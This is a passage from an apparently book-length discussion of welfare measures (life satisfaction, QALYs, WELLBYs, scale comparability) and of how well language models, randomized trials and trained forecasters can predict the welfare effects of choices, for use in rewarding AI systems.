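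Life satisfaction is a person's own overall judgement of their life, which can take into account pleasure, goals and anything else they care about. That makes it a popular compromise, but it still has the problem of adaptation, since people who get used to bad conditions may report being satisfied.

Economists often prefer to measure welfare by people's choices. If houses near a park cost more than similar houses elsewhere, the difference suggests what the park is worth to the buyers. Such evidence shows what people want, which can differ from what benefits them, as with Lonnie's glass of milk.

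The usual health measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at 60% of full health counts as 0.6. A common questionnaire for scoring health asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, so a lonely person with none of these problems gets the top score. NICE, the body that decides which medicines England's health service should fund, raised its standard cost limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026.

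Some agencies use several measures instead of a single score. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a headline set of seven for the UK, including life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health and greenhouse gas emissions per head. A list like this covers more aspects of welfare, but it can't rank two options when one improves health and the other improves trust.

### A case in which two measures disagree

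HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes a study, commissioned by the English water company Anglian Water, of what flooding costs its customers. The researchers matched records of real floods to a national survey, compared the life satisfaction of customers who had and had not been flooded, and converted the difference into money. Separate research had used stated preference, which here meant asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a flood.

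| Value per property | Water flood indoors | Sewer flood indoors | Sewer flood outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From life satisfaction | £42,172 | £145,220 | £16,375 |
| From stated preference | £32,869 | £101,500 | £7,200 |

Both measures rank the three kinds of flood in the same order. But if preventing one outdoor sewer flood costs £10,000, the company should pay for it according to the first measure but not the second.

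The disagreement resembles the one between hindsight and foresight feedback. The satisfaction figures come from people who lived through a flood, whereas the stated preferences come from people imagining one. This is a reason to trust the higher figures, but not a decisive one, because flooded and unflooded customers may differ in ways the data do not record, as the researchers acknowledged.

Measures of welfare differ even more on the value of money. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) reports that a one-point rise in life satisfaction for a year is worth about £80,000 if the estimate is based on the long-run effect of extra income, for which studies of lottery winners provide evidence. That is more than the roughly £70,000 at which the government values a whole year of healthy life. Extra money seems to raise people's satisfaction less than they expect, so an implausibly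 large sum is needed to match a one-point rise.

### The WELLBY and its official use

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Analysts usually measure life satisfaction with the UK Office for National Statistics question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They count WELLBYs by multiplying the change in points by the number of people and the number of years.

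HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low end comes from the QALY, which was worth £70,158. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is no better than being dead. A QALY therefore spans 7 points, and each point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The high end comes from an experiment in which 282 people's choices showed how they would trade income against life satisfaction. It gives £15,649 for someone on average earnings. The £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded figures.

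In the Treasury's example, a policy that raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year. Comparing two ways of raising satisfaction doesn't require putting a monetary value on it. One support programme for patients costs £2,000 per person and adds an average of 0.63 points over a year, which comes to £3,158 per WELLBY. Another costs £550 and adds 0.55 points, which comes to £1,000 per WELLBY, so it is better value.

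The WELLBY is still an official UK government measure. The February edition of *The Green Book* (2026), the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant spending, defines it and refers readers to the supplementary guidance for its value. In June, an MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update that guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version and announced no new one (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Some extension is under way, since Contracts Finder (2026) lists a £75,300 contract to put money values on community benefits.

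The government uses the WELLBY much more cautiously than an outcome check would. The Green Book treats value for money as a balanced judgement that also considers risk, the distribution of benefits and effects that nobody can price. HM Treasury has less confidence in satisfaction estimates for small changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, and almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions. Most everyday moral choices, such as whether to tell a friend an awkward truth, have effects about that small, so the scale suits them less well than it suits larger changes such as unemployment.

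### The level at which a life is neutral

Comparing longer lives with better ones requires a neutral level, n, at which another year of life neither benefits nor harms the person. Suppose a council can afford one of two programmes. Programme A raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points for 1,000 people for two years, or 600 WELLBYs. Programme B gives 20 people ten more years each at level 7, or 200 × (7 − n) WELLBYs.

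| Neutral level n | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 600 | 400 |

The programmes' ranking reverses when the neutral level, n, is 4, a threshold known in the Green Book as a switching value. Programme B comes out ahead by two to one at the Treasury's assumed level of 1. It also comes out ahead at a level of about 2, the estimate from a small British study by Peasgood and colleagues.

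The discussion paper considered 2 too high because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or less than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people whose lives are going terribly may stay alive for their children, out of fear, or in hope of something better. But n would have to be twice that study's estimate to change the decision here.

If the neutral level, n, were as high as 4, extending the life of someone at level 3 would count as harming them, even if they wanted to live. With a QALY still worth £70,158, the value of a WELLBY would also rise from £10,023 to £70,158 ÷ (8 − 4), or about £17,540.

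Ana's decision doesn't depend on n, because she and Bruno live for the same two years under either option. The neutral level matters only when a choice affects how long people live or who will exist.

### Whether every step on the scale is the same size

Suppose a programme can move one person from 3 to 5 on a self-reported welfare scale, or another person from 8 to 9. If each step represents the same amount of welfare, the first gain is twice as large. But if true welfare is the square of the reported number, the first person gains 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gains 81 − 64 = 17, so the second should get the help. We can't tell from people's answers alone which assumption is correct, because squaring leaves everyone in the same order.

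In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2015; journal version 2019) argue that this undermines most comparisons of average happiness. If everyone in one group reports 6, while half of a second group report 2 and half report 9, the first group has the higher average report, 6 against 5.5. But if welfare is the square of the reported number, the second group has the higher average welfare, 42.5 against 36.

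Stretching the scale can't reverse the ranking of two groups if, at every point on the scale, the same group has at least as large a share of people at or above that point. These two groups don't meet this condition. Everyone in the first group reports at least 6, compared with half of the second, but some people in the second group report 9 and nobody in the first does.

Bond and Lang's argument goes further. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so two people who both report 7 may not be equally happy. Even when two groups pass the test, the group with the higher reported average could have the lower true average. They conclude that one can almost never rank two groups by average happiness without strong extra assumptions, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. They apply this to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that people do not become happier as their country grows richer,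 and to changes in men's and women's happiness. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, they also question whether research has shown that marriage makes people happier.

Kaiser and Vendrik, in *How Threatening are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that such reversals require people to use the scale in implausible ways. Using data from Britain, Germany and Australia, Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of leaving a job, a partner or a home falls in nearly a straight line as reported satisfaction with it rises. This suggests that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, provided that the chance of leaving also falls in a straight line as true satisfaction rises.

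Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested scale use directly, with 1,268 people in the UK. They used four methods:

- They told half of the participants to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with the other half's.
- They asked people to rate their own height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall" and later asked for the actual figure.
- They did the same for weight.
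- They let people set the size of each step with sliders.

The number C measures how uneven the steps of a scale are. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step contains the whole difference between the bottom and the top. The four estimates of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, so people's scales are slightly uneven.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 72 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could change direction if the scale could be stretched by any amount, and about 20% could with plausible stretching. Mild unevenness in the scale could reverse that 20% only if it took a particular shape, so those results aren't necessarily wrong.

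Their formula also applies to the choice between moving someone from 3 to 5 and moving someone from 8 to 9. Squaring gives a C of 0.19, which is more uneven than any of the four estimates. But the two gains can be equal with a C of only 0.06, if the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 shrink to about 0.7 each and the step from 8 to 9 grows to about 1.4. Which steps are larger matters more than how uneven the scale is overall, and the methods disagree about which are larger. The height ratings suggest small steps around 3 and 4 and large ones from 8 upwards, which favours the person at 8. The comparison with people told to use equal steps suggests that the lower steps are slightly larger, which favours the person at 3.

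The replies to Bond and Lang therefore show that many findings about the direction of an effect still hold, such as that unemployment makes people less satisfied. An outcome check also needs the sizes of effects, because it adds one person's gain to another's loss. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that sizes are much less reliable. The estimated income needed to make up for unemployment can vary tenfold across plausible interpretations of the satisfaction scale.

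The discussion paper gives every point the same value whatever a person's starting level, partly because this is practical and partly because it seems fair. It rejects an alternative that would have put a higher value on a loss of 0.7 points for one person than on a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people.

### Whether two people's scores mean the same

Adding Ana's score to Bruno's assumes that a point means the same for both. Fabian et al. (2024) list this among the assumptions behind life satisfaction research, along with the assumption that people use the scale the same way over time. Bruno might report a 7 both before a bad fall and a year after it because he has recovered, or because he now compares himself with other people in his ward.

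In Ana's case, a small difference in how she and Bruno use the scale could reverse the ranking. Moving in scored 24.4 and the care home 24. If Ana rarely uses the ends of the scale, so that one of her points represents 11% more welfare than one of Bruno's, the care home scores higher.

Giving extra moral weight to Ana's years has the same effect on the total. The formula multiplies weight by welfare, so you can't tell from the total whether her years count for more because of how she uses the scale or because she matters more. The same is true of the person at 3 and the person at 8. Even if squaring is right, a prioritarian who gives the worse-off person's gain 7% more weight would help that person, because the gain would then count for 17.12 against the other person's 17. Designers who set weights without settling how people use the scale won't know how much priority they have given to anyone.

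### Asking language models for the scores

Surveys are slow, and nobody can survey the people in an imagined future, so a check that scores predicted or simulated outcomes might ask a language model how satisfied a person would be. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested how well this works for real people. They took 1,000 respondents in each of 64 countries from the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. They gave four models each person's age, income, health, job, country, sense of freedom and other characteristics, and asked each model to rate the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Then they compared these ratings with the people's own.

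The best two models, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B, missed by 1.57 points on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse, and Gemma 3 27B was last with 1.80. A linear regression missed by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to the satisfaction answers of 80% of the respondents before predicting the rest, while the models had only the descriptions. Even the regression's error shows how hard it is to predict an individual's satisfaction. Its average miss was about three times the drop in satisfaction from losing a job, which is about 0.46 points in the figures that HM Treasury cites.

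Many of these errors were systematic, so they would not cancel out over many people as random errors largely would. They were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people a welfare check most needs to identify. The models also understated differences between countries. After accounting for personal circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They underrated life satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and overrated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

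All four models exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health and underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter. Three also exaggerated the benefit of education. A system rewarded by such a model might learn to recommend a course that impresses people over a change that gives someone more control of their life.

In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that hearing unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowers it. Based on how similar the wording was, three of the models extended the pattern to things the papers had never mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles, but Claude barely did. Telling Claude that satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa improved its predictions there but also changed them for other regions. *Simulating human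 well-being with large language models*, the version published in the journal PNAS, concludes that models should not replace people's own reports.

These models are old, but newer ones share at least part of the problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their answers varied much less than people's, although they largely reproduced the links between well-being and social and economic circumstances. Three of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the models may be capable of better results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the World Values Survey more generally. With a prompt asking for a single answer, they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple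 prediction from demographic data.

Models look better at predicting choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model can do this just by picking the life most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will agree only 58% of the time. Knowing what most people would choose is useful for a check based on desires, but it may not help with Bruno, who could be in the other 30%.

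### When the measures disagree

A designer could reward a choice only when all the credible measures favour it. Programme B passes this test whether the neutral level is 1 or 2. Preventing an indoor sewer flood also passes when compared with preventing an outdoor one at the same cost. But measures can agree because they share a flaw. Mood and life satisfaction both adapt to hardship, so their agreement that Jayamma is doing well would add little. It would be more informative to combine a self-report with something that adaptation can't change, such as a medical examination or a record of which jobs were open to her.

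Weighting the measures always produces a verdict, which a public body with a budget to spend may need. The £13,000 value for a WELLBY is already such a compromise, since it gives two estimates equal weight. Combining satisfaction with capabilities is harder because they have no common unit, the same difficulty that arises when moral theories are combined by voting. The weights are also moral judgements. Whether the Calcutta widows count as worse off than the widowers depends on how much a designer trusts self-reported health. Running the calculation with several sets of weights would at least show which verdicts depend on the weights.

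The check could also give no reward when the measures conflict. This seems the best default for training, because it avoids teaching the learner a mistake by repeating a wrong reward over thousands of cases. It isn't neutral, though, because the learner would then handle those cases according to its other training, and many of them would involve people who have adapted to deprivation or whose lives are close to the neutral level. When a trained system advises someone, it can explain the conflict instead of hiding it in a total. It could tell Ana that Bruno would probably be healthier in the care home but more satisfied living with her, and ask which matters more to him.

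## How well the welfare effects of a choice can be predicted and observed

Before a system can predict that Bruno would be more satisfied living with Ana than in a care home, someone has to find out how that choice affects satisfaction. Suppose he moves in with her and rates his satisfaction 6 a year later. The effect of Ana's choice is the difference between that 6 and the rating he would have given in the care home. Statisticians call this unobserved rating the counterfactual.

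### Estimating the result that nobody sees

The usual substitute for the unobserved outcome is a comparison group of people who took the other option. This can mislead badly if the groups differed to begin with. Suppose that healthy parents rate their welfare at 7 and frail parents rate theirs at 4, wherever they live. Families are more willing to take in a healthy parent, so 80% of the parents who move in with family are healthy, compared with 30% of those who go into a care home. The average is then 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 for parents who move in with family and 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9 for the others. A system that learned from these records would wrongly predict that moving in with family raises a parent's welfare by 1.5 points.

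Researchers can correct for health if they have recorded it, but families also differ in ways that nobody records, such as how well they get on. Randomly assigning people to options deals with both kinds of difference, because it makes the groups alike on average in everything. Researchers can't randomly assign fathers to care homes, but a developer could randomly vary the advice a system gives and compare the people who received each version.

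Even with random assignment, chance hides small effects. Suppose the better option improves wellbeing by 0.1 SD on average, and we compare one person who got it with one who didn't. Each person's wellbeing varies by 1 SD, so the difference between them has a mean of 0.1 SD and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 SD. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the chance that the person with the better option is better off is Φ(0.1 / 1.41) = 0.53, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. Comparing one pair of people therefore identifies the better option only slightly more often than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

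Trials get around this by averaging over many people. By the usual standard, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and adding 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in both groups. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD therefore requires 15.7 / 0.01 = 1,570 people per group.

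| True effect (SD) | Single pairs that point the right way | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 63 |
| 0.23 | 56% | 297 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 6,280 |

If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the 0.23 SD row corresponds to the 0.46-point drop from losing a job. Most moral choices have smaller effects than that.

Trials of advice need even more participants, because some people ignore the advice. If the advice changes the behavior of only half its recipients, an effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to 0.05 SD, and the trial has to be four times as large.

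However, researchers can remove much of the noise by measuring the same people before and after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier one reduces the sample needed to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original size, or about 565 people per group instead of 1,570. A learner also needs less certainty than a scientist. With about 540 people per group and no earlier scores, the average would favour the better option 95% of the time. That is good enough for most training, but each comparison between two options still requires 1,080 people.

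### Trials of AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. People in eight groups each spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The groups differed in whether the model had instructions to stress safety, instructions to suggest concrete steps, and information about the user. A ninth group chatted with the model about hobbies.

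Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep and other measures into one wellbeing score, where one unit is usually close to 1 SD. The advice groups scored 0.02 lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Immediately after the conversation they had scored 0.09 lower, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less fun than thinking about a hobby.

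People who followed the model's advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but this gap doesn't show that the advice worked. In the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed the model's suggestions, the gap was 0.17, and suggestions about a hobby probably didn't solve anyone's problems at work. More likely, people who act on suggestions were already readier to make changes, or are quicker to report an improvement. Without the hobby group, an outcome check that compared followers with everyone else would have counted these differences between people as a benefit of the advice.

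Symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse in about 6% to 8% of participants, at similar rates in every group, including people who talked about hobbies. A developer who looked only at individual users would find many who took the model's advice and then got worse, and could penalize the model unfairly.

Giving the model information about the user was the only feature that made a lasting difference. People whose model had this information scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose model didn't, but no higher than the hobby group. The trial covered a single conversation with an older model, used a filter that blocked harmful replies, and compared advice with a friendly chat rather than with no conversation. It therefore leaves open whether AI advice can improve people's lives, but it does show that a learner could expect to gain little from following up ordinary advice a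 few weeks later.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and the third's had no personal information. Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalization did not affect these trends or people's confidence in their own abilities. The paper does not report effects on wellbeing, but it describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on social and emotional health.

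The researchers did find one change that matters for welfare. After five days, people whose chatbot wasn't personalized and people whose chatbot remembered them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group did not show the same drop. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who didn't. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations (SD), so it could easily have missed effects of 0.1 SD.

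### Forecasting the results of experiments

Trials are slow and need many people, so it would help to predict their results. Researchers often publish a pre-registration, a description of a planned study filed before the results are known. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave these descriptions to language models and asked how large the effects would be.

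Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the study plans, without seeing the finished papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Each question specified an intervention, an outcome and a group of people. One, for example, was about how much a shop's pricing rules would change the chance that a visitor buys something. The models answered with an average and a range, which Vivalt converted to SD units. Of 14,103 questions, 5,307 had a matching result in a paper. Vivalt dropped those whose results couldn't be converted to SD units or didn't measure quite what the question specified. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomized experiments.

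A model could appear to forecast well because its training data included the results. Vivalt therefore tested each model only on papers whose results became public after its training data ended, and gave it no web access. She also searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, abstracts and news stories, and excluded any paper for which she found one. Finally, she asked the models to report any results that were in their training data. They reported none for the papers in the sample but some for papers she had excluded, so this check seems to work. The forecasts were still more accurate than a simple average when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best predicted.

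The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 SD, so half of its forecasts were closer than that. A few large misses raised its average error to 0.098 SD. Squared error gives large misses more weight. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, a forecast of zero misses by twice as much as a forecast of 0.15 but has four times the squared error (0.01 versus 0.0025). The table compares several models with two simple methods on the same papers. The last column covers the 19 papers for which Vivalt could subtract the noise in the studies' results.

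| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After subtracting study noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Predicts the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, or 62% lower after subtracting the noise. This is a good result, because always predicting zero is hard to improve on when most effects are small.

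Five of the six models were also well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and these models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. The figure for the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was 65%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gives some indication of how hard an effect is to predict. A designer could therefore give no reward when the range for the difference between two options includes zero.

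Vivalt doesn't report how many of the outcomes measured welfare, but the list of studies suggests very few. Only one is clearly about how people feel, a trial of whether conversations with AI reduce loneliness, and it supplied 17 of the 1,459 questions, or 1.2%. A study of school phone bans may include some measures of wellbeing, but counting all 35 of its questions would bring the share to only 3.6%. More than half of the questions came from three experiments, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, racial discrimination by nursing homes and the motivation of job seekers. Other studies measured learning or whether people took their HIV medication, which affect welfare but aren't measures of it. Forecasting may also be easier for these studies than for most choices, since each study came with a detailed plan.

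After subtracting study noise, GPT-6 Astra's typical error is √0.0145 = 0.12 SD. If that accuracy carried over to welfare, and the model's errors for two options were independent and followed a bell curve, its typical error in the difference between them would be about 0.17 SD. When one option is better by 0.1 SD, the model would then pick it Φ(0.1 / 0.17) = 72% of the time. Observing one pair of people, with one person under each option, would identify the better option 53% of the time, and it would take about 70 pairs to match the forecast.

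A forecast's advantage over observed results disappears as results accumulate. Chance averages out over more people, but asking the model again produces nearly the same forecast. In Vivalt's reruns, the new forecasts had an average correlation of 97% with the old ones. A forecast is therefore most useful when there are few or no results, and a developer with thousands of results from a randomized trial should trust those instead.

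### Simulating the people in an experiment

Researchers can ask a model to play the participants instead of asking it for the effect. The model answers in the role of many different people, with and without the intervention, and the difference between the average answers is the predicted effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested this on 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. This was also true for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. In 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, the correlation was lower, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

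The predicted effects were systematically too large. This doesn't affect which of two options looks better if the model exaggerates both equally, but it can change the result when the check adds up gains and losses. Suppose that moving in would raise Bruno's satisfaction by 1 point and lower Ana's by 1.5. If a model doubles Bruno's gain but predicts Ana's loss correctly, the predicted total is +0.5 instead of −0.5.

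Li and Ji (2026) raised a more basic objection in April, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. A simulation can give answers close to real ones, which is often why researchers trust it, and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. Suppose people average 5.0 without an intervention and 5.2 with it. A simulation that gives 5.1 in both cases misses each average by 0.1 but predicts no effect, while one that gives 6.0 and 6.2 misses each average by a full point but predicts the effect exactly.

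Li and Ji used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries to show that models can predict individual answers fairly well but effects poorly. Three small, older models predicted people's beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would take action. Their errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions fitted to real answers, but their errors on effects were more than twice as large, at about 9 percentage points against 4.4. When the researchers chose the instructions that gave the most realistic answers, the predictions of effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

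The models were worst at predicting behavior. Belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with taking action among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the instructions. The simulations overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, which is a serious fault in a system meant to predict the results of advice. Larger models may do better, but a developer would have to test them on known effects. The 64-country comparison of life satisfaction doesn't provide such a test, because it had models estimate how satisfied people are, not how much a choice would change their satisfaction. Hindsight simulation has the same gap, since a believable story about Ana's next two years may still get the effect of her choice wrong.

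A forecaster's mistakes may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most for ethics. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an older GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 published field experiments. The model had to choose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a claim of no relationship, and it was right 78% of the time. Across repeats of each question, it was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%, and errors that consistent would not average out in training. It had particular trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

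Many moral choices also depend on how several people respond to each other. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups discussing foreign policy. The simulations got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons, but could misjudge its size. This is promising for predicting things like whether Ana's siblings would help out, though the result may not carry over to families, because their members have a longer history together than a discussion group does.

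### Training forecasters on events

A forecaster could also learn from its own record. A simple way to score its forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that Bruno will still be living with Ana in a year. If he is, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if he isn't, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

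If the true chance is 70%, an answer of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, where lower is better. An answer of 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, as does an answer of 50%. Forecasters score best on average by giving the probability they believe, so a developer can use the negative of the score as a reward without encouraging exaggeration.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and each included news headlines from before the forecast date. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model could have repeated a memorized answer.

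The first attempts made the model overconfident. It gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but not impossible. The cause was a standard step in the training algorithm that rescales the rewards for each question. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, an answer of 100% scores 0.01 better than an answer of 90% when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't, so it does worse on average. But if the algorithm compares only these two answers and rescales the gap to the same size every time, it rates the 100% answer much higher overall, because that answer scores better nine times out of ten. An outcome check could go wrong in the same way. If a system compared Jill's drugs A and B with rescaled rewards, the risk of killing John would count no more than the chance of a slightly better cure.

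Without the rescaling, the model was much less overconfident but sometimes wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced with penalties. On 1,265 new questions, their best version had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Betting prices on Polymarket scored 0.151.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a program instead of people to write the questions from news stories up to a certain date, and a separate model to find out from later news what had happened. Training on 5,120 of these questions improved a model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error. Before this training, the model did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, but afterwards it also beat a model seven times its size.

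*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the steady supply of results that AlphaZero got from its games. It describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. One asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day. In the evening, a model searches the web and makes its forecasts. A day later, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three models trained this way all improved over successive rounds.

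Each result still depends partly on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 attempts by leading models at 30 betting questions. Forecasts that rested on faulty reasoning, such as overstated evidence, were right about as often as the rest. The sample is small, and a larger one might show that good reasoning improves accuracy, but the finding means that rewarding the result will often reward bad reasoning. Chai and colleagues instead had another model score the search for evidence and the reasoning against a rubric, without knowing the outcome. A model trained with these scores as its reward did better than several much larger ones on new questions. So a judge's opinion of the reasoning may be a useful addition to the outcome check that was supposed to replace it.

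Applying these methods to welfare raises two further problems. News sites report election results and temperatures, but finding out how satisfied Bruno is would require asking him. Also, a forecaster trained on events learns what usually follows a choice, which may not be what the choice causes. In the earlier example, parents who moved in reported 6.4 and those in care homes 4.9, though where they lived made no difference. A forecaster without information about each parent's health could be perfectly calibrated and still wrongly predict for Ana that moving in would add 1.5 points. Training on the results of randomized trials would avoid this, but there are far fewer trials than news stories.

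### Whether AI forecasts as well as the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Half the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites. On the questions from forecasting sites, a system by the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute added that it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and that the margins of error overlapped. Around the same time, the blog Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI was still slightly behind the top professionals but would catch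 up in about six months.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also argues that AI systems may be copying the betting prices they see. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

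Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the suspicion about copying by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the price that came with each question. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that was clearly better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. 442 sets were significantly worse. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so the comparison between them and Cassi is fairer than Good Judgment suggests. The best systems are probably near the level of the best people on this kind of question.

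For welfare forecasts, access to market prices matters more than the ranking. On market questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the market price and 51.5 when they didn't, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. There is no betting market on whether Bruno will be happier with his daughter, so a welfare forecaster would have to predict that without a market price.

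### Which choices have predictable effects

Some effects are large enough to predict without a trial or a trained forecaster. Losing a job makes most people less satisfied, and curing a painful illness makes most people better off. An outcome check could reward a system for getting these cases right, but most people already agree on them.

The check could help most when many people face a similar choice, the options resemble those in past experiments, and the effect appears within months. Examples include whether a city should fund a tutoring programme and which kind of support to offer job seekers. Current models can often predict the direction and rough size of such effects, and a trial can then test the most important forecasts. Researchers would need to add more measures of wellbeing to these trials, because a model that forecasts exam results or job applications well may not forecast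 satisfaction well.

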